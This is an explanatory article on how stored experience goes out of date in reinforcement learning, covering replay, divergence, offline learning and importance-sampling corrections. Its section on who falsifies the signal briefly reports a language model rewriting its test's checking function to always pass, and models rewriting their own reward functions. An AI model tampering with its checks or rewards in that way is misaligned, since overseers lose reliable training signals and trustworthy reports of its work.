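# Outdated experience in reinforcement learning and the integrity of reward and value signals

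## What stored experience is and how it goes out of date

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The program is called the *agent*, and what it acts on is the *environment*, such as a video game, a robot and the floor under it, or a person typing to a chatbot. At each step the agent is in some *state*, takes an *action*, receives a *reward* (a single number) and moves to the next state. Many systems store a record of each step and keep training on it thousands or even millions of steps later. By then the agent behaves differently, and its task or surroundings may have changed too.

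Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through a corridor small enough to check by hand. It has three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from the top, and an exit at each end. The agent moves up or down one cell at a time. Leaving by the bottom exit gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and either exit ends the episode. A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state; the best policy here is always to go down. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes a reward count for less the later it comes. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it arrives one step later and 0.81 if it arrives two steps later. The *return* is the discounted sum of all rewards from a given step onwards. A *value function* estimates the expected return from a state, or from taking an action in a state. The second kind of estimate is called a *Q-value*.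 For an agent that plays the corridor perfectly, the Q-value of going down is 1 in cell 3, 0.9 in cell 2 and 0.81 in cell 1.

### Learning values and learning policies

One stored step is a *transition*: state, action, reward and next state, or (s, a, r, s′). Q-learning needs nothing else. After each transition it changes one estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Q(s, a) is the current estimate for taking action a in state s, the arrow means "replace with", and η is the learning rate, which sets how far the estimate moves. The maximum runs over every action a′ possible in the next state s′, so γ max Q(s′, a′) is the agent's current estimate of the discounted value of the best continuation. This term is zero after an exit. The reward plus this term is the *target*, and the whole bracket, the target minus the old estimate, is the temporal-difference error. Because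 the target itself contains an estimate, the method learns estimates partly from other estimates, which researchers call *bootstrapping*.

In Murphy's run, all estimates start at zero and η is 1. In the first episode, the agent wanders until it finds the bottom exit. Only its last move changes an estimate, and the value of moving down from cell 3 becomes 1. In the second episode, the value spreads to cell 2 (0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9), and in the third to cell 1 (0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81).

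Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The simplest, REINFORCE, plays one complete episode (a *rollout*; for a language model, one sampled response) and then updates

θ ← θ + η Σₖ γᵏ⁻¹ Gₖ ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ)

θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, typically the weights of a neural network, and η is again a learning rate. The sum Σₖ runs over the steps k = 1, 2, 3 and so on of the episode. Gₖ is the return from step k onwards, and γᵏ⁻¹ discounts later steps. π(aₖ | sₖ) is the probability that the policy gives to the action it took in state sₖ, and ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ), the gradient of that probability's logarithm, is the direction in which to move θ to make the action likelier. Actions with high returns after them get the biggest push.

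The algorithm tries to increase the expected return, which is the sum of the returns of every possible episode, each weighted by its probability under the current policy. Nobody can compute that sum for a realistic task, so the algorithm averages over sampled episodes. The average, and therefore the formula, is right only if episodes appear in the sample as often as the current policy would produce them.

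### Why anyone keeps old data

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adopts Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook distinction between on-policy and off-policy methods. On-policy methods evaluate or improve the policy that is making the decisions, while off-policy methods evaluate or improve a different policy from the one that generated the data. The policy that produced a stored sample is its *behaviour policy*. REINFORCE is on-policy, so training it on old rollouts without correction introduces a bias.

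Q-learning is off-policy because its target uses the best next action, regardless of what the agent did next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts it with SARSA, which uses the value of the next action the agent actually took and so learns about the behaviour policy, including its random exploration. Murphy notes that when a lookup table holds the Q-values, Q-learning learns the correct Q-values from any source of transitions, even logs of a system that never learned, provided the data keep covering every state and action and the learning rate shrinks suitably. With a neural network in place of the table, this guarantee no longer holds, and the estimates can diverge.

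A *replay buffer* stores past transitions or rollouts. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used one to train a network on seven Atari games from the screen image alone, and beat earlier methods on six of them. Training ran for 10 million frames, the buffer held the latest million, and each update drew 32 transitions at random. Replay allows each transition to be used in many updates. (In the corridor, replaying the three useful moves of the first episode in reverse order would fill in all three values at once, without a second or third episode.) Random sampling also avoids training on consecutive frames, which are nearly identical and make updates noisy. Mnih and colleagues also worried about a feedback loop in which an agent that currently prefers to go left collects mostly data from the left, trains on that, and can get stuck. Mixing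 in the behaviour of many older policies makes this less likely.

Experience can also go out of date when training is spread over many machines, a practice that Leike, Krueger and colleagues credit with major improvements in deep reinforcement learning in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). Some machines can collect experience while others train, so the policy may have been updated several times before a rollout reaches the trainer. This lag is called the sample's *staleness*. Methods that are close to on-policy can still use slightly stale data. For example, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient method, reuses its data for a few passes and limits how far the policy can drift during them, as *Policy as Data* (2026) describes.

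### Four ways for a true record to age

A record goes out of date when the policy, the value estimates that enter its target, the reward function, or the environment changes, not just because time passes. A record that was false when written can mislead even if nothing changes. The corridor can illustrate all five cases. In each row of the table, only one thing changes.

| Case | Stored transition | Since then | Effect on a learner today |
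|---|---|---|---|
| Policy changed | (cell 2, up, 0, cell 1) | The agent went up half the time; now it does so 5% of the time | Still accurate, but up is ten times commoner in the old data than under the current policy |
| Bootstrapped target changed | (cell 2, down, 0, cell 3) | The estimate for cell 3 has risen from 0 to 1 | Still accurate; its target was 0 and is now 0.9 |
| Reward function changed | (cell 3, down, 1, bottom exit) | The designers have moved the reward to the top exit | The stored reward is 1; the current reward function gives 0 |
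| Environment changed | (cell 1, down, 0, cell 2) | A wall now separates cells 1 and 2 | The next state is wrong; the move leads nowhere but its target is still 0.81 |
| False when written | (cell 1, up, 1, top exit) | Nothing | The move earned 0; the stored reward was always wrong |

How much a changed policy matters depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning can still use the upward move from cell 2, because it shows what going up does regardless of which policy chose it. REINFORCE would average over old episodes in the wrong proportions unless their weights were corrected by an importance ratio (the current policy's probability of the action divided by the behaviour policy's).

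The changed target is subtler, because a transition contains only inputs for calculating the target, not the target itself. A learner that recalculates the target at every replay gets 0.9, which is as good as its current estimates. A system that had saved the original 0 with the transition would keep training towards 0. Mnih and colleagues point out that targets in Q-learning depend on the weights being trained, unlike those in ordinary supervised learning, which stay fixed throughout training.

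When the reward function changes, the *reward label*, the reward value stored with the sample, no longer matches the task. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, study a task with two end points, one with a reward of 4 and the other with a reward of 2. The 4 later drops to 1, which reverses the best course of action across most of the map, and from then on the agent trains only near that end point. A large buffer keeps supplying transitions with the label 4. A small buffer soon discards them, but it also discards what the agent had learned about the rest of the map, which was still correct. Their remedy is to delete the oldest records only near new ones. Relabelling, which means recomputing the stored rewards with the current reward function, is another option where that function is available.

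In *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026) trained a simulated walking robot and compared using the whole buffer with using only the newest 10,000 transitions. When the robot's actuators permanently lost half their strength partway through training, dropping the old data raised the average return from 177 to 323. When the actuators alternated between full and half strength, dropping the old data lowered the return from 481 to 290, because the old transitions kept becoming correct again. When the strength never changed, dropping the old data lowered the return by about a fifth, from 936 to 735. Each figure averages only five training runs, but the gaps are several times the standard errors.

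These results cast doubt on using a transition's age to judge whether it is outdated. Yang and colleagues measured the probability that a randomly chosen outdated transition is older than a randomly chosen valid one. This probability was 1.00 after the permanent change, but under alternation it averaged 0.54, barely above the 0.50 expected by chance.

Even data that are somewhat wrong can be worth keeping. Yang and colleagues show why with a simple model in which a learner estimates one quantity from m old observations and n fresh ones. Every observation has noise variance σ², and the old ones are off by a fixed amount D. The weight on the old data that minimises the expected squared error is

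w = (σ²/n) / (D² + σ²/m + σ²/n)

Suppose there are 900 old observations and 100 fresh ones, with σ² = 1. If nothing has changed (D = 0), the old data should get a weight of 0.9, their share of the total. That weight falls to 0.47 if the old data are off by 0.1, and to 0.01 if they are off by 1. The model leaves out neural networks and changing policies, so it explains the direction of the experimental results but not their size.

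Stored transitions can be harmless despite coming from an outdated policy, yet damaging because they come from an outdated environment. *GB-DQN* (2025), a Q-learning variant for changing environments, makes no correction for outdated policies, but it favours recent transitions when sampling because its buffer mixes transitions from before and after a change. Some common sampling rules worsen the problem. Prioritised replay, for example, favours transitions with large temporal-difference errors, on the theory that the agent has the most left to learn from them. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) observes that once the value function has adapted to a new environment, the transitions with large errors are often the outdated ones, so prioritised replay samples them more often. Training can itself change the environment when several agents learn together,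 because each agent is part of the others' environment. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives each agent's value function a "fingerprint" that indicates how old a sample is.

The false record in the last row of the table causes an error even though nothing has changed. With a learning rate of 1, its label sets the value of going up from cell 1 to 1, compared with 0.81 for going down, so the agent heads for the wrong exit. In cell 2 the two directions tie at 0.9. A learner that used each transition once would correct the error the next time it tried the top exit, but a learner with a buffer can draw the false record repeatedly for as long as the buffer holds it.

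### Who makes the signal false

Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they train the agent on a *proxy reward* and hope that it tracks the *intended reward*. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward while doing worse on the intended one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, under which two reward functions are hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. For example, suppose an owner values three clean rooms equally but rewards a robot only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but less intended reward (1 against 2). If policies may mix actions at random, any proxy that ranks policies differently from the intended reward is hackable, unless one of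 the two functions is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more practical definition, in which hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less intended reward than some reference policy, such as typical human driving.

*Reward tampering* is the special case in which the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish interference with the reward function from interference with the information it receives. Leike and colleagues list the parts an agent could tamper with: the human feedback that trains a reward model, the observations the model scores, the code that runs it and the machine register that holds the result. In an example from *RH-Detect* (2026), a language model with access to its test file replaces the checking function with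 one that always reports a pass.

It is uncertain how readily agents do this unprompted. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which language models were trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. The models then rewrote their own reward functions in under 1% of trials. According to the review, such a training sequence may not arise naturally.

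*Poisoning* is the deliberate falsification of training data by an outside party. It differs from hacking and tampering in who causes the false signal, and the buffer may not record that. Suppose the designers of a corridor intended to reward only the bottom exit, but the buffer contains the entry (cell 1, up, 1, top exit). If their reward function carelessly rewards any exit, the label accurately records a bad proxy, and the agent is hacking that proxy when it takes the short way out. If the agent altered the scoring program, it tampered. If an intruder edited the file, the entry is poison. A faulty sensor could have produced the same four fields, and so could a correct reward function from a time when the top exit did earn a reward.

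For any system that learns from past experience, we should ask when old data makes the learned signal wrong, and when an agent or an outsider can exploit that data or use it to hide manipulation of the reward.

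## From 1992: why learning values from old data can diverge

Researchers first replayed stored experience to save time. *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1991) presented the idea at a conference, but later papers usually cite a journal article from the following year, *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1992). Learning programs of the time used each transition for one update and then threw it away. Lin thought this was wasteful because some experiences are rare and others, such as those that damage a robot, are costly to obtain.

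Lin's test was a survival game on a grid of 25 by 25 cells. The agent hunted for 15 pieces of food while four enemies chased it, and it saw only the area around it. Small neural networks estimated the values. After each game, the agent replayed between 4 and 12 of the latest 100 games, favoring recent ones, and went through each backwards, as in the corridor example. Replay made learning much faster, but in the first of two studies it did not significantly change how well the agents played after 300 training games.

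Lin set two conditions for replay. The laws of the environment should not change, or at least not quickly, and the agent should replay only actions that its current policy might still choose. The second condition is obvious for a learner that estimates the value of states under its current policy, because replaying old mistakes lowers those estimates. It is less obvious for Q-learning, which can learn from any policy's data when it stores values in a lookup table. Lin explained that a network has no separate entry for each state, so an update for one state also changes the estimates for many others, and a long run of bad actions can spoil the estimates for good ones. In the experiments, Q-learning did about equally well whether it skipped actions with a current probability below 10%, 1% or 0.1%, but it did badly when it skipped nothing.

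### Two states and one weight

Three years later, *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) gave an example in which such spillover makes learning diverge. The usual textbook version has seven states, eight weights and no rewards, so the correct value of every state is zero, and the weights can represent that answer exactly. The data cover the seven states equally, but the policy being evaluated would go to the seventh state and stay there. Temporal-difference learning on these data drives the weights towards infinity. *Baird Counterexample is Solved* (Yao, 2023) reports that researchers still use the example to test and compare off-policy algorithms.

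*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) uses a smaller example, found by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy, to build intuition. It has two states and a single weight w. The first state's estimated value is w, and the second's is 2w. The first state always leads to the second, and every reward is zero, so the correct weight is 0.

Suppose the learner replays only the transition from the first state to the second. The target is 0 + γ · 2w, and the old estimate is w. The update is therefore

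w ← w + η(2γw − w) = w[1 + η(2γ − 1)]

If γ is greater than 0.5, the bracket is greater than 1 and every replay moves w further from zero, whether it started positive or negative. Raising the estimate for the first state towards its target also raises the target, by nearly twice as much. Hanna's lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin start with w = 10, η = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. Each update then multiplies w by 1.098, and after 50 updates w is about 1,072.

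Now add a transition from the second state that ends the episode with a reward of zero. Its target is 0 and its old estimate is 2w. A change in w moves this estimate twice as fast, which puts a factor of 2 into the gradient, so the update is

w ← w + η(0 − 2w) · 2 = w(1 − 4η)

With η = 0.1, this multiplies w by 0.6. Replaying each transition once multiplies w by 1.098 × 0.6, or about 0.66, so w soon vanishes. An agent that ran through these two states would record the transitions equally often, so fresh data would give the right answer, but an unbalanced buffer may not. Five replays of the first transition for each replay of the second still shrink w by about 4% a round, but six make it grow by about 5%.

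Every record in this example is accurate. The reward function and the environment have not changed, and the learner recalculates its targets at every replay. The run that converges to the correct values and the run that diverges differ only in the proportions of their data.

Sampling the two states equally often is not always safe, however. In the version that van Hasselt and colleagues use, the second state usually leads back to itself instead of ending the episode. Its update then pulls w towards zero only weakly, because most of the target is the same inflated estimate. An agent running through the states would compensate by visiting the second state many times for each visit to the first. A learner that samples the two equally gets too few of these corrections, and if the episode almost never ends from the second state, w diverges for any γ above about 5/6.

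Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) explained the pattern in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*. They studied linear function approximators, in which each estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state, and proved that temporal-difference learning converges if it samples states as often as the process itself visits them. In each update, the learner first computes targets, which are closer to the true values than its current estimates if the error in each state counts in proportion to how often the process visits it. The learner then fits its weights to those targets, which cannot increase the error if each state counts in proportion to how often it appears in the training data. Each update therefore shrinks the error when the two sets of proportions match, but when they differ, fitting can add more error than the targets removed. The paper also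 proves that for any fixed sampling distribution over two or more states, and for discount factors within a certain range, some process and set of features make the weights diverge. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy credit Richard Sutton with noticing that the known counterexamples all sampled states independently of the process.

### The deadly triad

These failures come from combining function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, which Sutton and Barto call the *deadly triad* in their textbook. Removing any one of the three stops the divergence in the two-state example. If each state has its own table entry, replaying the first transition moves the first state's estimate to γ times the second's, where it stays, possibly wrong but finite. If the learner's target is the observed return instead of an estimate, the target is zero and w shrinks. If the data come from the current policy, the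 second state appears often enough to correct the first state's estimate.

This rule is less certain to hold for neural networks. *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) lists convergence proofs only for lookup tables and linear approximators. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a three-state process in which a nonlinear approximator's estimates diverge even on-policy. They called their approximator somewhat contrived and left open whether a neural network's estimates could also diverge.

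Gradient temporal-difference methods, which Sutton and others began developing in 2008, do converge on Baird's example, though slowly, according to Yao. Van Hasselt and colleagues wrote in 2018 that such remedies had mostly not been extended to nonlinear approximators and that few practitioners had adopted them.

### Why the Atari player worked anyway

The deep Q-network (DQN), the Atari system of Mnih and colleagues, has all three parts of the triad. It estimates values with a neural network, bootstraps after a single step and trains on data from a mixture of its own past policies. It also drops Lin's filter and replays old actions whether or not the current policy would choose them. Yet it learned to play many games with a buffer of a million transitions. Zhang and Sutton (2017) observe in *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay* that this buffer size later became the field's default.

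The 2015 version of DQN added a *target network*, a frozen copy of the value network that is replaced only occasionally as the main network trains. The learner computes its targets from this copy, so an update no longer immediately changes its own target. In the two-state example, if w′ is the frozen weight, replaying the first transition moves w towards 2γw′, or 1.98w′, where it stops until the next copy. If the learner copies the weight every 50 updates, w roughly doubles in that time instead of growing 107 times, but it still grows without bound. Van Hasselt and colleagues also conclude that the target network slows divergence on this example without preventing it.

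A richer approximator can prevent divergence. When the two-state example was given a second adjustable number u, making the estimates w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), the values first rose sharply and then returned to zero. A neural network has far more freedom than this to treat two states differently, which might explain part of DQN's success.

In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) looked for a condition that separates the cases where learning is stable from those where it can diverge. They approximated how one update changes all the Q-values and asked when that update is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the largest difference between any two sets of Q-values. They used this analysis to build a learner for continuous control that stayed stable without a target network and performed near or above the best methods of the time on standard simulated-robot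 tasks.

### How often values diverge in practice

To find out how common divergence is, van Hasselt and colleagues trained 336 variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, three times each. That makes more than 57,000 runs, each of about 20 million frames. The variants differed in four ways:

- how they computed the target
- how many real rewards they added up before bootstrapping (1, 3 or 10)
- how large the network was
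- how strongly replay favoured transitions with large errors

The last of these was a proxy for how off-policy the data were, because favouring some transitions makes the mix of training data differ from what the agent encounters.

The experimenters clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 and used γ = 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in size. They called any estimate beyond 100 *soft divergence*. No run diverged so far that the computer could not represent the numbers, but soft divergence occurred in 61% of runs with the plain Q-learning target, and estimates often climbed above a million before falling back below 100.

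Two changes to the target helped. One was the target network, and the other reduced overestimation. The maximum in the target tends to pick actions whose values are overestimated, so even errors that average zero push targets upwards. *Double Q-learning* reduces this effect by using one network to select the action and another to estimate its value. The usual version combines both changes by selecting the action with the main network and evaluating it with the frozen copy. Its rate of soft divergence was about 10% across all network sizes. A variant that still used separate networks for selection and evaluation, but took its values from the main network, had a rate of 33%, so both changes seem to matter.

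Relying less on bootstrapping made a larger difference. Plain Q-learning diverged softly in 94% of runs when it bootstrapped after one step and in 21% when it bootstrapped after ten. Stronger prioritisation raised the rate from 52% to 77% for plain Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning. With plain Q-learning, the rate also rose from 53% for small networks to 67% for larger ones, although the researchers had expected larger networks to behave more like lookup tables and diverge less. The larger networks still played better.

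Most runs with impossible values scored poorly, but some plain Q-learning runs played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000, apparently because the inflation did not change the ranking of the actions. An agent that always takes the action with the highest value chooses equally well whether that value is 10 or 1,000, as long as the right action has it. Soft divergence is therefore a useful warning sign but an imperfect measure of harm.

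The study offers limited evidence about old data because no agent had to learn from data that its own behaviour could not refresh. Every agent kept playing, and the buffer held its most recent million transitions. Prioritisation changed only the mix of transitions sampled from that buffer.

### Actions the data never tested

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, stopped adding new experience and found a much worse problem, which they called *extrapolation error*. The network assigns unrealistic values to actions missing from the stored data, and those values enter the training targets.

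In the three-cell corridor, for example, suppose the buffer holds only downward moves, whose correct Q-values are 1 in cell 3 and 0.9 in cell 2. The network also produces a value for going up from cell 3, a move the buffer doesn't contain. Say that value is 2. The target uses the highest Q-value in the next cell, so the target for going down from cell 2 becomes 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, twice the correct value. The error then spreads to cell 1. An agent that could still act would try going up from cell 3, receive no reward, and correct the estimate, but an agent limited to the buffer has no data on that move to correct it with.

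Acting therefore tests the actions whose values the network overestimates, as well as supplying extra data. Fujimoto and colleagues argue that this testing explains much of the success of DQN and related algorithms. These algorithms are off-policy in principle, but they usually learn from data that their own recent policies produced with a little random exploration.

The experiments used a simulated one-legged robot that hops, and a learner named DDPG, a form of deep Q-learning for continuous actions in which a second network learns to output the action with the highest estimated value. In each of three tests, a new DDPG agent learned only from what another agent had collected:

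- **Final buffer.** Another agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise in its actions, and the new agent received everything it had recorded.
- **Concurrent.** Two agents trained side by side from the same growing buffer, but only one of them acted.
- **Imitation.** A trained expert recorded a million transitions.

In all three tests, the agent that could not act did much worse than the one that collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. When trained on expert data, it quickly came to prefer actions the expert never took and failed to learn the task.

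The concurrent test is the most relevant to outdated experience. In every trial the agent that acted did far better than the passive one, and its value estimates stayed stable. Both agents used the same algorithm and the same records, so the age of the data cannot explain the gap. Fujimoto and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between the states and actions in the buffer and those the passive agent's policy would produce, which began with the agents' different initial policies. Reweighting the data towards the current policy would not have been enough to correct this, because weighting cannot add actions that were never recorded.

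### Staying close to the data

Lin had discarded records that did not fit the current policy, whereas Fujimoto and colleagues kept the policy close to the records. Their method, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), trains a generative model to propose actions like those in the data for a given state. A second network can adjust each proposal slightly, and BCQ then takes the action with the highest estimated value. The method is close to imitation with a single proposal and no adjustment, and approaches ordinary Q-learning when both are unlimited. BCQ estimates value with two networks and gives more weight to the lower estimate, which penalises states where the two disagree.

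Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, with a lookup table and an environment without randomness, the value estimate of a policy has no extrapolation error, whatever the reward function, if and only if the policy takes only actions in the data. If the data consist of complete episodes, the table version of their method, BCQ, does at least as well from any recorded state as the policy that collected the data. The proof does not extend to neural networks, but in the hopping tests and others like them, BCQ matched or beat the data-collecting policy every time, and its value estimates were stable. Simple imitation beat BCQ only on the expert data. On 100,000 transitions from an expert whose actions were random 30% of the time and noisy otherwise, BCQ clearly outperformed the demonstrator, while imitation and standard deep Q-learning both did poorly.

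The problem also occurs with discrete actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) compared methods on Atari games, using data from a single policy. The existing algorithms did worse than both the policy that produced the data and an ordinary DQN that learned by playing the games. A version of BCQ for discrete actions outperformed all the existing algorithms, and the best-performing algorithms also had the most stable value estimates.

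Another way to be conservative is to change the value estimates instead of the choice of actions. Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a penalty to the training loss that lowers the estimates for actions the learner favours, relative to those for actions in the data. The maximum then picks an untested action only if its estimate is still the highest despite the penalty. With either approach, the agent may pass over a better action because nobody recorded it. Neither approach detects a false reward, which enters the target in the same way as a true one.

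### Reward and repetition

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, describe a feedback loop, which they call a *self-reinforcing trap*, that can arise even when no data is missing. Deep Q-networks for games commonly use one encoder for all states and a separate output for each action. Raising an action's value in one state therefore also raises its value in similar states, usually including the next one. If a replayed transition has a positive reward, its action soon has the highest estimated value in the next state too. The maximum in the update target then selects that action, which raises the target, and the next replay starts from a higher estimate.

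They also derived a limit for it. If the values of the action in the two states rise together, each replay has the effect

Q ← r + γQ

which settles at r/(1 − γ). For a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99 the limit is 100, even if the reward comes only once and the true value is 1. A hundredfold error of this kind would never cross the threshold that van Hasselt and colleagues used for soft divergence. The limit also depends on the two estimates being equal. In the two-state example the second estimate is twice the first, each replay multiplies the old value by up to 2γ instead of γ, and there is no limit at all.

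The evidence for the trap is suggestive. In the Atari game *Alien*, which has 18 actions, Chen and colleagues counted how many of the 32 transitions in each training batch had a best next action that matched the action just taken. The count stayed well above chance. But the player moves through corridors, where continuing in the same direction is often correct. The count also included all the transitions in a batch, not only those with a positive reward.

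Most earlier remedies for inflated targets combine several estimates. The methods Chen and colleagues survey include averaging past networks, taking the lowest of several estimates, and predicting a whole distribution of returns and cutting off its top end. Their own method limits how far bootstrapping can amplify a value, and it combines an ensemble of return distributions to make the choice of action less sensitive to noise. It also limits the few network weights that grow out of proportion when the replay ratio is high. The method scored competitively and trained more stably on Atari-100K, a benchmark that allows very little play, and on Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels.

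## From 2000: correcting for the policy that produced the data

Accurate records can mislead a learner when they come in the wrong proportions. One remedy, which statisticians call *importance sampling*, is to weight each record to correct the proportions. *Conditional Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Learning* (2019) credits *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) with introducing it to off-policy reinforcement learning.

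### Where the ratio comes from

Let π(a | s) be the current policy's probability of an action and b(a | s) the behaviour policy's. Let x(a) be anything that depends on the action, such as the return that follows it. The learner needs the average of x under π but has samples from b. Multiplying and dividing each term by b(a | s) changes nothing:

Σₐ π(a | s) x(a) = Σₐ b(a | s) · [π(a | s) / b(a | s)] · x(a)

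The right-hand side is an average over the behaviour policy's actions, with each x multiplied by the bracket, which is the importance ratio, ρ. In the corridor, the agent used to go up from cell 2 half the time and now goes up 5% of the time. The ratio is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for going up and 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for going down, so 50 old moves in each direction count as 5 up and 95 down. The method only works if the behaviour policy sometimes took every action the current policy might take.

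The weight for a whole episode is the product of the ratios of its actions. The environment's probabilities also affect how likely an episode is, but they are the same under both policies and cancel, provided that the environment has not changed since the data was collected. A reward cannot depend on actions taken after it, so Precup and colleagues weighted each reward only by the ratios of the actions before it, which shortens the products and keeps the estimate unbiased.

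### Why long products fail

An episode with one hundred ratios of 1.05 has a weight of about 131, and an episode with one hundred ratios of 0.95 has a weight of about 0.006. The first counts about 22,000 times as much as the second, even though the two policies differ by only 5% at each step.

The *effective sample size* measures how much data is left after such weighting. For episodes with weights w, it is

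(Σw)² / Σw²

A hundred episodes with equal weights have an effective sample size of 100. If one of them has a weight of 131 and the rest have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 3.

Few real episodes have a hundred ratios on the same side of 1, so the damage is usually smaller than these extremes suggest. If the ratios at different steps are independent and each has variance v, the effective sample size after T steps is roughly the number of episodes divided by (1 + v)ᵀ. Suppose the behaviour policy chose evenly between two actions at every step. Ratios of 1.05 and 0.95 would then leave an effective sample size of 78% of the number of episodes after 100 steps, while ratios of 1.2 and 0.8 would leave 2%. The corridor's ratios of 1.9 and 0.1 would leave 0.3% after only ten steps.

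Precup and colleagues also studied an estimate that divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes, so a huge weight enlarges the denominator as well as the numerator. This estimate is biased in small samples but converges to the right answer, and it is often faster and more stable in practice. It cannot recover the information in episodes whose weights are close to zero.

### Retrace: limiting how far later errors reach

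One-step Q-learning can learn off-policy without an importance-sampling ratio, but it spreads rewards slowly and depends heavily on bootstrapping. A longer stretch of recorded rewards reduces both problems, but those rewards depend on the actions the behaviour policy took next.

Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016), in *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning*, introduced an algorithm called Retrace for this purpose. Given a stored sequence that starts with action a₀ in state s₀, it makes the update

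Q(s₀, a₀) ← Q(s₀, a₀) + η [δ₀ + γc₁δ₁ + γ²c₁c₂δ₂ + …]

Here δₖ is the temporal-difference error at step k, with the next state's value averaged over the current policy's actions. The coefficients c, called *traces*, set how much of each later error counts towards the first estimate. Using the full ratios as traces would bring back the unstable products. Retrace truncates each ratio at 1:

cₖ = λ min(1, ρₖ)

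λ is a constant between 0 and 1 that can fade distant steps further. The product of the traces can now never exceed 1. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Off-Policy TD-Learning via Generalized Bellman Operators* (2021) confirms that this removes an exponentially large factor from the variance. In the corridor, a stored upward move passes back a tenth of the later errors, while a stored downward move passes back all of them instead of 1.9 times as much.

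Truncating the traces does not change the values that the learner converges to. Once the Q-values are correct for the current policy, every δₖ averages zero, so its weight no longer matters. Munos and colleagues proved that, with a lookup table and any traces between zero and the full ratio, each averaged update reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. Small traces slow learning and temporarily bias the values, because the learner makes less use of recorded rewards and more use of its current estimates, which may be badly wrong early in training.

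Tree backup, an earlier method from Precup and colleagues, uses the current policy's probability of the action as the trace. This is also stable, but it discards information even from fresh data. If the policy picks each action with probability 0.5, the weight halves at every step, while Retrace keeps it at 1. When Munos and colleagues replayed short sequences on 60 Atari games, Retrace scored best on 30 games and tree backup on 15.

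Retrace can still cut traces too much. If a ratio of 0.1 is followed by one of 10, the weight should be their product, 1, but Retrace gives 0.1 because it truncates the second ratio to 1. Munos and colleagues suggested letting later ratios compensate for earlier ones, and *Improving the Efficiency of Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning by Accounting for Past Decisions* (2021) proved convergence for traces of this kind too.

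### V-trace: evaluating a policy in between

Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) faced the problem of outdated policies at scale in *IMPALA*. In their system, many machines play and send their sequences to a central learner, which can process 250,000 frames a second.

IMPALA learns the values of states, not of state-action pairs. A state's value averages over actions, so even the first recorded action needs a ratio. The correction, V-trace, computes the target

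v₀ = V(s₀) + ρ̂₀δ₀ + γc₀ρ̂₁δ₁ + γ²c₀c₁ρ̂₂δ₂ + …

where V(s) is the estimated value of state s and δₖ = rₖ + γV(sₖ₊₁) − V(sₖ). The same importance ratio appears in two truncated forms, cₖ = min(c̄, ρₖ) and ρ̂ₖ = min(ρ̄, ρₖ), with separate limits c̄ and ρ̄.

As in Retrace, the limit on c affects only the speed of learning, but the limit on ρ̂ changes which policy's values are learned. The values converge to those of a policy whose action probabilities are proportional to min(ρ̄ b(a | s), π(a | s)). In the corridor with ρ̄ = 1, this gives min(0.5, 0.05) = 0.05 for going up and min(0.5, 0.95) = 0.5 for going down. Scaled to sum to 1, these become 9% and 91%, so the learner evaluates a policy that goes up 9% of the time, compared with 5% for the current policy and 50% for the old one. A limit of 1.9 or more would remove this bias, while a limit near zero would give the values of the old policy.

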